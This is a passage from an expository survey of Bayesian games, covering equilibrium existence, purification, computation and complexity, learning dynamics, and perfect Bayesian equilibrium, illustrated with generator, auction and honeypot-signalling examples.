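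Athey's proof begins with finitely many actions. An increasing strategy is then a step function, defined by the threshold types at which the player switches to the next higher action. She showed that any weighted average of the thresholds of two optimal strategies gives another optimal strategy. This convexity allowed her to apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a combination of strategies that are best responses to one another. For continuous actions and payoffs, she took the limit as the steps became finer. The result covers oligopolies with private costs and many auctions, and the sequence of finite games suggests a way to compute the equilibrium.

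Her theorem requires each player's type and action to be a single number. But a generator may know both its fuel cost and something about demand, and may submit an entire schedule. Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, extended the theorem to such cases by replacing convexity with a weaker property, that each player's set of best responses can be continuously shrunk to a single strategy without leaving the set.

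A strategy is a best response if it is optimal for almost every type. When no single type has positive probability, a player can therefore change gradually from one best response to another by switching more and more types to the new strategy, and every strategy along the way is also a best response. Reny used this method to prove that an equilibrium exists in a price-competition game where the firms' prices rise with their costs but need not rise with their private information about demand. Single crossing helps to verify the conditions of his theorem, but some games satisfy them without it.

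### Games without an equilibrium

For some time after Milgrom and Weber's paper, nobody knew whether a game that failed their condition could lack an equilibrium. Robert Simon settled this in 2003 with a three-player game that has no equilibrium in measurable strategies, which are those regular enough for expected payoffs to exist. The game does have equilibria, but only in non-measurable strategies, which nobody could write down.

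*A Bayesian Game without ε-equilibria* (Simon and Tomkowicz, 2017) describes a game that has no equilibrium in measurable strategies because of how the players' information is structured. Each state of the world belongs to a countable group of states that is common knowledge among the players, and each group has probability zero. An equilibrium exists within any one group, but there are uncountably many groups, and no measurable strategies are in equilibrium on all of them.

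Simon's example left open whether players could always come close to an equilibrium. *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria* (Hellman, 2012) shows that they cannot always do so, even with two players and two actions each. The state includes an infinite sequence of coin tosses. After one result of the current toss, a player chooses between a sure 0.3 and an action that pays 1 if the opponent plays "up" and 0 otherwise. After the other result, the sure payoff is 0.7 instead. The opponent faces the same kind of choice, based on the next toss and the first player's response to the toss after that, so the dependence never ends. For small enough $\varepsilon$, no measurable strategies keep every type within $\varepsilon$ of its best payoff. Small changes to the payoffs or beliefs do not restore an equilibrium.

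The ex ante and interim forms give different results in this game. Simon and Tomkowicz note that Hellman's players can come as close as they like to an ex ante equilibrium, because types that choose badly barely lower the average payoff if they are rare enough. They then construct a three-player game that has no ex ante approximate equilibrium within 1/1000.

In *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, Hellman and Levy show that a condition called separability determines whether a measurable equilibrium is guaranteed when each type considers only finitely or countably many states possible. A state's common knowledge component consists of that state, every state that some player cannot rule out there, every state that some player cannot rule out at those states, and so on. Separability holds when some well-behaved set contains exactly one state from each component. If it holds, every game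 with that information and finitely many actions has a measurable equilibrium. If it fails, some choice of beliefs and payoffs produces a game without even an approximate measurable equilibrium.

In one of Hellman and Levy's examples, the state is an amount of money, positive or negative. Player 1 learns its size but not its sign, and player 2 learns the size of the amount plus one. The component containing 0.3 also includes −0.3, 0.7 and 1.3. The numbers from 0 to 1/2 include exactly one member of every component, so an equilibrium exists whatever the payoffs. Hellman and Levy then add a player who learns the amount but is unsure whether to multiply or divide it by some whole number. This links every amount to all those that differ from it by a rational number, and no well-behaved set contains exactly one member of each resulting component.

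A digital controller stores finitely many digits and chooses from finitely many settings, so a model that represents it exactly always has an equilibrium. An equilibrium may not exist if a modeller replaces a large finite game with a continuous one to get a game that is easier to solve. Hellman warns about this common practice.

### Purification of mixed strategies

In the substation game, the company guards North with probability 2/3 even though guarding either site gives it the same expected payoff. It has no reason to prefer these odds to any others, which makes mixed strategies hard to accept as a description of how people act. Harsanyi answered this objection in 1973 by treating a mixed strategy as an approximation to play in a Bayesian game where nobody randomises.

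Suppose the company gains a small extra amount $\varepsilon x$ from guarding North, perhaps because the security team is already nearby, and only the company knows $x$. The attacker likewise gains $\varepsilon y$ from striking North and keeps $y$ private. Both $x$ and $y$ are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each player now follows a cutoff, choosing North if its private number is high enough. Writing $p$ for the probability that the company guards North and $r$ for the probability that the attacker strikes there, the types exactly at the cutoffs are indifferent when

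$$p = \frac{4 + \varepsilon(1 - r)}{6}, \qquad r = \frac{2 - \varepsilon(1 - p)}{6}.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the company guards North whenever $x$ exceeds about 0.32, which happens 67.8 per cent of the time. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, $p$ approaches 2/3 and $r$ approaches 1/3. Almost every type strictly prefers one action, but an opponent who cannot see $x$ or $y$ faces the same odds as in the mixed equilibrium. Harsanyi proved that the mixed equilibria of almost all finite games arise in this way.

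In some games, players can replace mixed strategies exactly with pure ones. A player with a continuous type can use a fine detail of that type, such as the later digits of a cost, in place of a coin flip. Athey points out that the standard theorems of this kind require finitely many actions, payoffs that do not depend directly on other players' types, and types that are independent, at least once the players' common circumstances are fixed. Correlation is a problem because a rival may be able to predict the detail from its own type, and some games with correlated types have no pure equilibrium.

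### Several equilibria

The two generators have only one equilibrium because, when firm 1 changes its output and firm 2 reacts, firm 1's best response moves by only a quarter of the original change. According to *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025), Mason and Valentinyi generalised this kind of reasoning and showed that the equilibrium is unique in games where repeated responses shrink differences between strategies.

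Many Bayesian games have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two grid operators share a line, and a repair by either one benefits each of them by 1. Each operator privately knows its own repair cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.8, independently of the other's. Kojevnikov and Song study a game with this payoff structure, and with these costs it has three equilibria. In two of them, one operator always repairs the line and the other never does. In the third, each operator repairs the line if its cost is below 4/9, so there is about a 20 per cent chance that neither does and a 31 per cent chance that both do.

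In all three cases, each operator acts optimally given what it expects of the other, so the definition of equilibrium alone does not determine which case will occur. A designer can choose one equilibrium for programmed devices and load its strategies into all of them. Human operators need an agreement or an established custom to coordinate. If they have neither and each expects the other to pay, the line stays broken, and neither operator's strategy is a best response to the other's.

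### When the analyst does not know what the players have observed

Everything so far assumes that the analyst knows the players' types and their distribution. In practice, the analyst may know the range of generating costs but not whether firm 1 has hired someone to estimate its rival's costs. *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (Bergemann and Morris, 2013) therefore separates the basic game from the information structure. The basic game consists of the actions, the payoffs and a prior over the payoff-relevant state $\theta$. The information structure describes what the players observe about the state and about one another.

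To find every possible outcome at once, they imagine a mediator who knows the state and privately recommends an action to each player. Let $\mu(a, \theta)$ be the probability that the state is $\theta$ and the mediator recommends the actions $a$. This distribution is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if it agrees with the prior over states and every player is willing to obey:

$$\sum_{a_{-i},\, \theta} \mu(a_i, a_{-i}, \theta)\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}, \theta) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i}, \theta)\big] \ge 0$$

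for every player $i$, recommendation $a_i$ and alternative $a_i'$. A player who hears only its own recommendation must have no reason to do something else.

These distributions are exactly the outcome distributions that Bayesian Nash equilibria can produce under some information structure. If each player in such an equilibrium is told only the action it would have chosen, instead of everything it observed, that action remains best because it was best after each observation that led to it. Conversely, each of these distributions arises from an equilibrium in which the players' private observations are the recommendations themselves. No mediator needs to exist, and an analyst can use the concept without knowing what the players have observed.

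Firm 2 certainly knows its own cost, so the generators need a version that gives players some information at the start. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, provide one, in which players observe a given set of signals and possibly others. Whatever firm 1 has learned, its best output is half of 80 minus the output it expects from firm 2. Averaging over everything it might have learned gives

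$$\bar q_1 = \frac{80 - \bar q_2}{2}, \qquad \bar q_2 = \frac{80 - \bar q_1}{2},$$

where the second equation comes from averaging firm 2's best responses in the same way. Both averages must therefore be 26.67, and the average price must be 46.67. The 2013 paper proves a similar result for large populations with linear best responses. The spread of prices does depend on information. The gap between the high and low price is 10 if firm 2's cost is secret and 6.67 if both firms know it. An analyst who has no idea how much firm 1 has found out can therefore forecast the average price with confidence, but not how much the price will vary.

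Inference from past behaviour is also harder. Bergemann and Morris found that, in the class of games they studied, an analyst cannot tell from data on actions and states whether players raise or lower their own actions when others raise theirs, unless the analyst assumes something about the players' information.

A designer who recommends the actions in a Bayes correlated equilibrium can get that outcome but may get a different one. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, gives an example with two agents, each of whom has a target action. One of them, chosen at random, does best by playing its target whatever the other does. The other wants to play its target only if the first agent does. If a designer tells them their targets but not their roles, both playing their targets is an equilibrium, but so is both doing the opposite. Revealing the roles removes the bad equilibrium, because the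 first agent will play its target and the second will follow. Whitmeyer proved that recommending actions is always enough only for a designer who assumes the agents will play the equilibrium the designer likes best.

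## Computing a Bayesian Nash equilibrium

Two linear equations were enough to find the equilibrium of the two generators. Most Bayesian games can't be solved so simply, so a computer has to search for an equilibrium.

The most direct approach is to rewrite the Bayesian game as an ordinary one and give it to a standard solver. A player who picks one of $m$ actions for each of $k$ types has $m^k$ pure strategies. A generator with 3 possible outputs and 2 cost levels has 9 pure strategies, but one with 10 of each has 10 billion. The payoff table for two of the larger generators would need $10^{20}$ cells.

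Treating each type as a separate player, as Harsanyi did in his existence proof, avoids this table. The computation needs only a probability for each action of each type, which is 100 numbers for the larger generator. In a two-player game, the equilibrium conditions on these numbers are linear once the set of actions that each type uses with positive probability is fixed. But these sets have to be guessed, and ten types with three actions each already allow $7^{10}$ combinations, or about 282 million, for one player.

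Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Convergence of Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Infinite Bayesian Games under Discretization*, give a formulation that does not list these combinations. Let $U_i(t_i)$ be what type $t_i$ expects to earn under a candidate pair of strategies, and let $w_i(t_i)$ be a number at least as large as what that type could earn from any action. The computer chooses the strategies and the numbers $w_i$ to minimise

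$$\sum_i \sum_{t_i} \alpha_i(t_i)\,\big[w_i(t_i) - U_i(t_i)\big],$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are positive. Each bracket is at least as large as the type's possible gain from deviating, so the sum reaches zero only at an equilibrium. The problem is hard in general because $U_i$ multiplies one player's probabilities by the other's. In a zero-sum game, however, weighting each type by its probability makes these products cancel. That leaves a linear program, which computers solve quickly. A substation game in which the attacker always gains what the company loses is therefore manageable even if both sides have many types.

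### Why there is no fast general method

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, proved that deciding whether a Bayesian game has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard, even with two players in identical positions and equally likely types. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

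Their proof turns the set cover problem into a game. An example of set cover is deciding whether sensors at $k$ sites, chosen from a longer list, can monitor every line in a power grid. In the corresponding game, each player has $k$ types and picks either a site or a line. Picking a site always earns at least 1. Picking a line earns 3 if the opponent has picked a site whose sensor cannot monitor it, and loses $3k$ otherwise.

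If $k$ sites cover the grid, each player can assign one of them to each type. The opponent then watches any line with probability at least $1/k$, so picking a line loses on average and nobody deviates. If no $k$ sites cover the grid, the opponent's choices always leave some line unwatched, and a player can earn 3 by picking it. Conitzer and Sandholm also ruled out pure equilibria in which anyone picks a line. The types don't affect payoffs in this game. They only let each player spread its choices over $k$ sites without randomising.

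Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, but finding one can be hard. The relevant complexity class is PPAD, which contains search problems whose solutions must exist because a path with one known end must have another. Computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in this class, called PPAD-complete, have no fast algorithm. Rubinstein (2016), in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding even an approximate Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which no type can gain more than some fixed amount $\varepsilon$ by deviating, is PPAD-complete for two players with 14 actions each.

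Without private information, a two-player game with 14 actions each is easy to solve, because each player has 16,383 possible sets of actions to randomise over and a computer can try every pair of sets. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of types. Rubinstein started with a network of many small players, each with two actions and at most three neighbours, where every link joins players on opposite sides. He then let each player in a Bayesian game act for all the small players on one side. A random draw selects a link, and each player's type is the small player at its end of the link.

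Payoffs in this game depend on a player's own type but not on its opponent's, so each action has to be labelled with the small player it is for. Seven labels are always enough, because a small player only needs to tell its own neighbours apart. Giving every small player a separate name would require a huge number of actions. Combining the seven labels with the two actions gives 14 combinations.

These are worst-case results, so a particular market or network may still be easy to solve. Rubinstein's $\varepsilon$ is also an unspecified constant, so a fast method for coarser approximations may exist. But even a simple, familiar game can be hard. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues, 2024) shows that with finitely many values and bids, and bidders who may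 hold different priors, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard and finding a mixed one is PPAD-complete.

The same work also identifies an easier case, in which all the bidders' values come independently from one distribution. A computer can then find an approximate equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy. The running time grows polynomially with the auction's size, but may grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

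### Repeated best response

Many methods start with a guess, compute each player's best response to it, and repeat. If the strategies stop changing, they form an equilibrium. Suppose firm 1 in the generator example starts with an output of 40, which it would choose if it were the only seller. Firm 2's best response averages 20 across its two cost levels, and firm 1's best response to that is 30. The next two rounds give 27.5 and 26.9. Each round reduces the distance from the equilibrium output of 26.67 to a quarter of what it was.

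When types are continuous, a strategy is a function that must be stored in finite form. *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (Reeves and Wellman, 2004) uses piecewise linear strategies with finitely many pieces. The method applies to two-player games in which each player's type is a single number drawn from a piecewise uniform distribution. Payoffs must be linear in the types and actions, but the formula can depend on how the two actions compare, for example on which bid is higher.

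Against a piecewise linear strategy, a player's expected payoff is quadratic in its own action on each of several ranges. The best action is either at the edge of a range or where the payoff's slope is zero, and each of these candidates is a linear function of the player's type. The computer picks the best candidate for each type, which produces another piecewise linear strategy. If the payoff formula has $I$ cases, the type distribution has $J$ pieces and the old strategy has $K$, the new strategy has at most $2(I-1)(J+K-2)$ breakpoints. Each round therefore takes polynomial time, though the strategies may become more complicated from one round to the next.

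One example is a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the rival bids its full value, a bid of $a$ wins with probability $a$. A bidder with value $t$ then expects to earn $(t-a)a$, which is highest at $a = t/2$. If the rival bids half its value, a bid $a$ of up to 1/2 wins with probability $2a$. This doubles the expected profit but leaves the best bid at $t/2$. Bidding half one's value is therefore a best response to itself, so it is an equilibrium for both bidders to do so. Reeves and Wellman's program found this equilibrium in one round.

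The program did less well on a supply chain with two producers in series. Each producer has a private cost between 0 and 1, and the consumer is known to value the finished good at about 1.55. Each producer names a price, and trade happens only if the two prices total at most 1.55. When the program started from a strategy that earlier researchers had proposed, it ended up alternating between two strategies. In one, a producer asks for 0.75 if its cost is at most 0.75, and otherwise asks for a price too high for trade to happen. The other is the same, but with 0.80 in place of 0.75.

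Each of these strategies is a best response to the other, so they form an equilibrium if each producer uses a different one. A longer cycle would not have given an equilibrium. Reeves and Wellman also derived by hand an equilibrium in which both producers use the same strategy. The program had not reached this strategy, but returned it unchanged when they supplied it as the starting point. They left open which games converge.

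### Replacing continuous types by a grid

For games outside this class, a modeller can replace each continuous range of types with a finite grid and solve the resulting finite game. Huang and Zhu studied this method for two players with finitely many actions, whose payoffs and prior density change continuously with the types. They divided each range into $n$ equal intervals and gave every type in an interval the strategy of its grid point. They proved that as $n$ grows, some sequence of these solutions converges to an equilibrium of the original game. How often each action occurs across a range of types converges, but the action of a particular type may keep changing.

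No particular grid is guaranteed to reproduce the equilibria of the continuous game. Reeves and Wellman tried the first-price auction with nine values and nine bids, the whole numbers from 0 to 8. The solver found an equilibrium close to bidding half one's value, but bidders with values of 5 and 8 randomised, which no bidder does in the continuous game's equilibrium. When they instead made each player bid a fixed fraction of its value, in steps of 0.05, bidding 45 per cent was an equilibrium as well as bidding 50 per cent. Finer grids also take much longer to solve. On their computer, the nine-value game took 90 minutes, and adding two more values and bids raised this to 23 hours.

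Huang and Zhu's algorithm tests each solution in the original game. It refines the grid until no player can gain more than a chosen amount on average by deviating, or until the grid reaches a maximum size, in which case it may not have found such a solution.

In *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Distributed Incomplete-information Aggregative Games*, Zhang, Chen and Qin (2023) give an explicit error bound for continuous actions. They place the grid points so that each interval has the same probability, and they limit how fast costs and the prior density can change with the types. The most a player can gain on average by deviating is then proportional to the widest gap between neighbouring grid points. However, their grid gives every combination of types the same probability, which is correct only if the types are independent.

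### Computation by devices in a network

Zhang and colleagues use their grid to let devices compute an equilibrium without a central computer that knows every device's costs. The method applies to aggregative games, in which a player's cost depends on its own action and the average of everyone's actions. For example, households choosing when to charge their cars may care about total demand but not about which neighbour causes it.

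Each device starts with the prior, its own cost function, an action for each of its grid types and an estimate of the average strategy. In every round, it

1. takes a weighted average $u_i$ of its own estimate and those its neighbours have sent;
2. moves each type's action a small step in the direction that lowers its expected cost given $u_i$, staying within the permitted range;
3. adds the change in its own contribution to $u_i$, and sends the result to its neighbours as its new estimate.

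Writing $r$ for the round, $g_i$ for the gradient of expected cost, $\alpha_r$ for the step size, $\Pi_i$ for the return to the permitted range and $h_i$ for the device's contribution to the average, the updates are

$$s_i^{r+1} = \Pi_i\big(s_i^r - \alpha_r g_i^r\big), \qquad v_i^{r+1} = u_i^r + h_i(s_i^{r+1}) - h_i(s_i^r).$$

The weights keep the mean of all the estimates $v_i$ equal to the true average, although no device has access to it. Links may change between rounds, but those that appear within some fixed number of rounds must together connect the whole network. The step sizes must shrink, and their sum must be infinite while the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on.

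Zhang and colleagues state that the strategies then converge to the equilibrium of the grid game, but their proof has a gap. They assume that each player's cost is strictly convex in that player's own action, and infer that the game is strictly monotone. This inference fails because monotonicity also restricts how the players affect one another. For example, suppose two devices each choose a number from 0 to 1, and device $i$ has cost $\tfrac{1}{2}x_i^2 - 2x_i x_j$. This is an aggregative game with strictly convex costs, but it has one equilibrium where both choose 0 and another where both choose 1, and a strictly monotone game has at most one. The convergence result needs monotonicity as a separate assumption, which the two generators satisfy.

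In a simulation of five competing firms, the strategies converged, but the paper gives inconsistent ranges for the firms' types and outputs. The method also depends on every device sending honest estimates, since the update does not check them.

### When learning converges

One simple form of learning is to repeatedly move a strategy a small step towards a higher payoff. Researchers often prove that this converges by using monotonicity or the weaker Minty condition, under which the step never points away from the equilibrium. In *Stability Beyond Minty*, Höhener and Bichler (2026) studied price competition in which even the Minty condition fails.

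The firms sell identical goods, each firm privately knows its cost, and the lowest price wins all the sales. With two firms, costs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and demand of $1-p$ at price $p$, a firm with cost $c$ charges $(1+2c)/3$ in equilibrium. The learning program represents the pricing strategy, which all the firms share, as a piecewise linear function. In each round, it calculates how one firm's profit would change if that firm altered the slope of each segment while its rivals kept theirs fixed. It then adjusts the shared strategy in the direction that would raise that firm's profit.

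Höhener and Bichler proved that the Minty condition fails arbitrarily close to the equilibrium when strategies can be any continuous function in their class. A small step can then increase the distance from the equilibrium, so they could not use this distance to prove convergence. They looked instead for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and that falls as learning proceeds. If one exists, learning with suitably shrinking steps converges from every starting point, even with random errors in the calculated gradients.

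Their program searches for a polynomial with these properties. It expresses the required inequalities using sums of squares, which cannot be negative, so it replaces infinitely many checks with one finite optimisation problem. They tested it on 81 games with two to four firms and two to four segments, each with three ways of scaling the steps, for 243 cases in all. The solver returned a candidate function in every case, including 111 where they had confirmed that the Minty condition fails.

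In six cases the required rate of decrease had rounded to zero, so those candidates do not establish convergence. The evidence for the other 237 is numerical, because the solver works with rounded numbers and its output needs further checks before it counts as a proof. All the games have a known equilibrium in which price is a straight-line function of cost. The search needs much more computation as the number of segments rises. The results also concern one program updating a strategy that all firms share, so they do not show that rival firms learning separately would reach the equilibrium.

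### Checking a candidate

An analyst can check a candidate equilibrium without knowing how anyone found it. For each type, the analyst finds the highest expected payoff available against the other players' strategies and subtracts what the candidate action earns:

$$\varepsilon_i(t_i) = \max_{a_i} U_i(a_i, s_{-i} \mid t_i) - U_i(s_i(t_i), s_{-i} \mid t_i).$$

The candidate is an exact equilibrium if this gain is zero for every type. Suppose the generators stop early, with firm 1 producing 27.5 and firm 2 producing 30 at low cost and 20 at high cost. Firm 1 cannot gain by deviating. A low-cost firm 2 would do best by producing 31.25, but this would raise its profit only from 975 to about 976.56. The high-cost type could also gain about 1.56, so the strategies form an approximate equilibrium with $\varepsilon$ of about 1.56.

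With finitely many types and actions, checking how much players could gain by deviating from a given strategy profile is far easier than finding an equilibrium. The result depends on whether the analyst reports the largest gain across types or the average. Rubinstein limits the gain of every type, while Huang and Zhu limit only the ex ante average, as do Zhang and colleagues.

With continuous types, checking an equilibrium means checking how much a bidder could gain by switching to its best response at infinitely many values. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (2018) shows how to bound these gains using a finite set of values. If a bidder makes the same bid throughout an interval of values, its expected profit is linear in its value. Its best-response profit is convex, so within the interval it lies on or below the straight line joining the profits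 at the two ends. The gain anywhere in the interval is therefore at most the larger of the gains at the two ends.

For example, suppose the rival in the first-price auction bids half its value, and a bidder bids 0.25 whenever its own value is between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.4 it expects to earn 0.075, while the best bid would earn 0.08. At 0.6 it expects 0.175, while the best bid would earn 0.18. No type in the interval can gain more than 0.005 by changing its bid. This argument requires independent values, because if values were correlated, a bidder's beliefs about the rival would also change with its own value.

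Even if players can gain little by deviating, their strategies may not be close to those of an exact equilibrium. If both bidders bid 45 per cent of their values, neither can gain more than 0.005 by deviating, but a forecast of the winning bid based on these strategies would be 10 per cent too low.

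## Updating beliefs over several moves: perfect Bayesian equilibrium

In the games so far, players chose without seeing one another's moves. When one player moves first and another observes the move, it may reveal information about the first player's type. Bayesian Nash equilibrium also has a weakness in these sequential games, because it can depend on threats that no player would carry out.

*Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a market. The firm is strong or weak with equal probability, and the incumbent does not know which. If the firm enters, the incumbent can share the market and earn 50, or start a price war and earn 0 against a strong entrant or 1 against a weak one. The entrant gains if the incumbent shares the market and loses if there is a price war.

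Sharing is better for the incumbent than fighting against either type. Yet the game has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which the incumbent plans to fight and both types of entrant stay out. Staying out is a best response to the plan, and the plan is a best response to staying out because the incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight an entrant it never faces.

In games without private information, theorists rule out such threats with subgame perfection, which requires equilibrium play in every part of the game that forms a complete game by itself. Here the incumbent cannot tell which type has entered, so no complete game starts at its decision and subgame perfection does not rule out the threat.

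### Strategies and beliefs

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium specifies what each player believes at every point where it might have to move, including points that the equilibrium strategies never reach. First, every move must be optimal given the player's beliefs and everyone's strategies from then on. Second, the beliefs must follow from the prior and the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The incumbent's threat to fight fails the first condition because fighting earns at most 1, less than sharing earns, whatever the incumbent believes. The incumbent must therefore share, and both types enter.

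Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, gave the concept a formal definition, and other economists have since proposed alternatives. The definition is simplest for a signalling game, in which a sender with a private type $\theta$ chooses a signal $m$, and a receiver sees the signal but not the type and chooses an action $a$. If type $\theta$ has prior probability $p(\theta)$ and sends $m$ with probability $\sigma(m \mid \theta)$, the receiver's belief after seeing $m$ is

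$$\mu(\theta \mid m) = \frac{p(\theta)\,\sigma(m \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta')\,\sigma(m \mid \theta')}.$$

The receiver picks the action with the highest expected payoff under this belief, and each sender type picks the signal that earns it the most given the receiver's responses. Models of multi-stage intrusions and of trust between sensors repeat this belief update after every move.

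*Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024) sorts the equilibria of signalling games into three classes. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal and the receiver learns the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing. Anything in between is a semi-separating equilibrium, in which some types usually randomise and the signal shifts the receiver's belief without fully revealing the type.

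### A machine that may be a decoy

Suppose an operator's network contains real machines and decoys. The operator can make any machine look plain or hardened at no cost. An intruder knows the proportion of decoys but sees only how a machine looks before deciding whether to attack it. The defender's payoff comes first:

| | Intruder attacks | Intruder leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Real machine** | −10, 10 | 0, 0 |
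| **Decoy** | 5, −15 | 0, 0 |

If the intruder thinks the machine is a decoy with probability $q$, attacking earns it $10(1-q) - 15q = 10 - 25q$ on average. It therefore attacks if $q$ is below 0.4 and leaves if $q$ is above.

A separating equilibrium is impossible. If real machines looked plain and decoys looked hardened, the intruder would attack the plain machines and leave the hardened ones alone. The defender would then do better to make its real machines look hardened, saving 10, and its decoys look plain, gaining 5. The opposite arrangement fails for the same reason. In every equilibrium, the intruder must attack plain-looking and hardened-looking machines equally often. If it attacked machines with one look more often, the defender would give that look to all its decoys and none of its real machines, and the intruder would do better to attack machines with the other look.

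Now suppose every machine looks plain. With 30 per cent decoys, the intruder attacks, and the defender loses an average of 5.5 per machine. With 50 per cent decoys, the intruder would lose 2.5 on average by attacking, so it leaves and the defender loses nothing.

Whether the 50 per cent case is an equilibrium depends on what the intruder would believe if it found a hardened machine. Nobody hardens anything in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. If the intruder would put the chance of a decoy at 40 per cent or more, it can leave hardened machines alone too, and no machine gains by changing its look. But the intruder might reason that operators harden what they most want to protect, and put the chance of a decoy at only 10 per cent. It would then attack hardened machines, every decoy would gain 5 by looking hardened, and pooling would no longer be an equilibrium.

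Semi-separating equilibria also exist. Suppose that 50 per cent of the machines are decoys, and that 60 per cent of the decoys and 50 per cent of the real machines look hardened. A machine that looks hardened is then a decoy with probability 0.55, and one that looks plain is a decoy with probability 0.44. The attacker learns something from a machine's appearance, but not enough to make attacking either kind worthwhile.

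### Beliefs after unexpected moves

Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, observed that signalling games typically have many equilibria because the receiver can interpret an unexpected message in many ways. A common choice is to assume that the receiver keeps its prior belief after such a message, which Rasmusen calls passive conjectures. This assumption supports the pooling equilibrium with 50 per cent decoys, since 50 per cent is above the 40 per cent threshold. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium doesn't require it and also permits some strange beliefs.

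Perfect Bayesian equilibrium eliminates threats that no belief could justify, but it allows threats that rest on an odd belief. Rasmusen shows this by raising the incumbent's payoff from fighting a weak entrant from 1 to 60. If weak and strong entrants are equally likely, fighting earns 30 on average and sharing the market earns 50, so the incumbent shares and both types enter. In another perfect Bayesian equilibrium, both types stay out because the incumbent would believe any entrant was weak with probability 0.9, and would fight for an expected payoff of 54. That belief implies that weak firms are nine times as likely as strong ones to enter by mistake, which nothing in the game explains.

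The competing definitions differ on this point. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, give an example with three firms. A firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2, and a firm that doesn't earns 0. Firms A and B choose simultaneously, and C sees only B's choice before making its own. Suppose all three are expected to invest, but C sees that B hasn't. C should still invest only if it thinks the probability that A invested is at least 1/2. Sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept from 1982, treats unexpected moves as independent mistakes, so C must remain certain that A invested. Merotto and Wolitzky's definition lets C suspect that a common shock affected both A and B.

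### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps proposed a test that rules out some of the stranger beliefs. It applies to signals that no type sends in equilibrium. If a type would do worse by sending such a signal than it does in equilibrium, even with the receiver's most favorable response, the receiver should assign that type zero probability after seeing the signal. If some type would then be sure to gain by sending the signal, the equilibrium fails the test.

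In symbols, let $u^*(\theta)$ be type $\theta$'s equilibrium payoff and $u(\theta, m, a)$ its payoff from sending $m$ and receiving the response $a$. Let $BR(T, m)$ be the set of responses to $m$ that are optimal under some belief confined to the types in $T$. If $\Theta$ is the set of all types, the types that survive are

$$T(m) = \Big\{\theta : \max_{a \in BR(\Theta, m)} u(\theta, m, a) \ge u^*(\theta)\Big\},$$

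and the equilibrium fails if, for some signal $m$ and type $\theta$,

$$\min_{a \in BR(T(m), m)} u(\theta, m, a) > u^*(\theta).$$

Rasmusen applies the test to a university that admits doctoral students in economics, where 90 per cent of potential applicants hate the subject and 10 per cent love it. A rejected applicant loses 1. The applicant and the university each gain 20 if the university admits a lover of economics, and each lose 10 if it admits a hater. There is a pooling equilibrium in which nobody applies, because the university would assume that any applicant was probably a hater. But a hater loses by applying whether or not the university admits them, so the test rules out haters as applicants. The university must then treat any applicant as a lover and offer admission, so lovers would apply.

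The pooling equilibrium with 50 per cent decoys passes the criterion. A decoy would gain by looking hardened if that drew an attack, and a real machine would be no worse off if the intruder left it alone, so the criterion rules out neither type. If hardening costs the defender a small amount, the criterion rules out real machines, because the intruder already leaves them alone and they could only lose by looking hardened. A decoy might still gain from an attack, so the intruder would have to conclude that a hardened machine was a decoy. This is the opposite of inferring that operators harden what they value, and the pooling equilibrium would stand.

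In the argument for the criterion, an imagined sender explains its move by saying something like "I would have no reason to do this unless I were one of the types that could gain". Wolitzky reports an objection, known as the Stiglitz critique, that the model should include such speeches if players can make them. Some newer approaches derive the receiver's beliefs from a learning process in which senders try out every signal. Others add noise so that no observation is impossible. For example, if the intruder's scanner sometimes misread plain machines as hardened, a "hardened" reading would be possible even when no machine was hardened. If the scanner misread decoys and real machines equally often, that reading would leave the intruder's belief at 50 per cent.

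### The best proportion of honeypots

Security engineers call decoys of this kind honeypots. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) credits Carroll and Grosu with pioneering the use of signalling games to study them, in networks where honeypots make up a fixed share, such as 10 or 15 per cent. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the defender choose the share.

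In this model, the signal is whether a machine looks busy or quiet. Real machines have work to do, so the defender cannot choose their signals, and each looks busy with a fixed probability $\gamma$. The defender chooses the proportion of honeypots $p$ and how often they look busy. If $\gamma$ is strictly between 0 and 1, real machines produce both signals, so the intruder never sees an unexpected one and Bayes' rule always determines its belief.

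The payoffs in their simulations, with the defender's first, include a cost of 5 for maintaining a honeypot and 80 more for making it look busy:

| | Looks quiet | Looks busy |
|---|---|---|
| **Honeypot, attacked** | 5, −20 | 15, −110 |
| **Honeypot, left alone** | −5, 0 | −85, 0 |
| **Real machine, attacked** | −20, 10 | −40, 30 |
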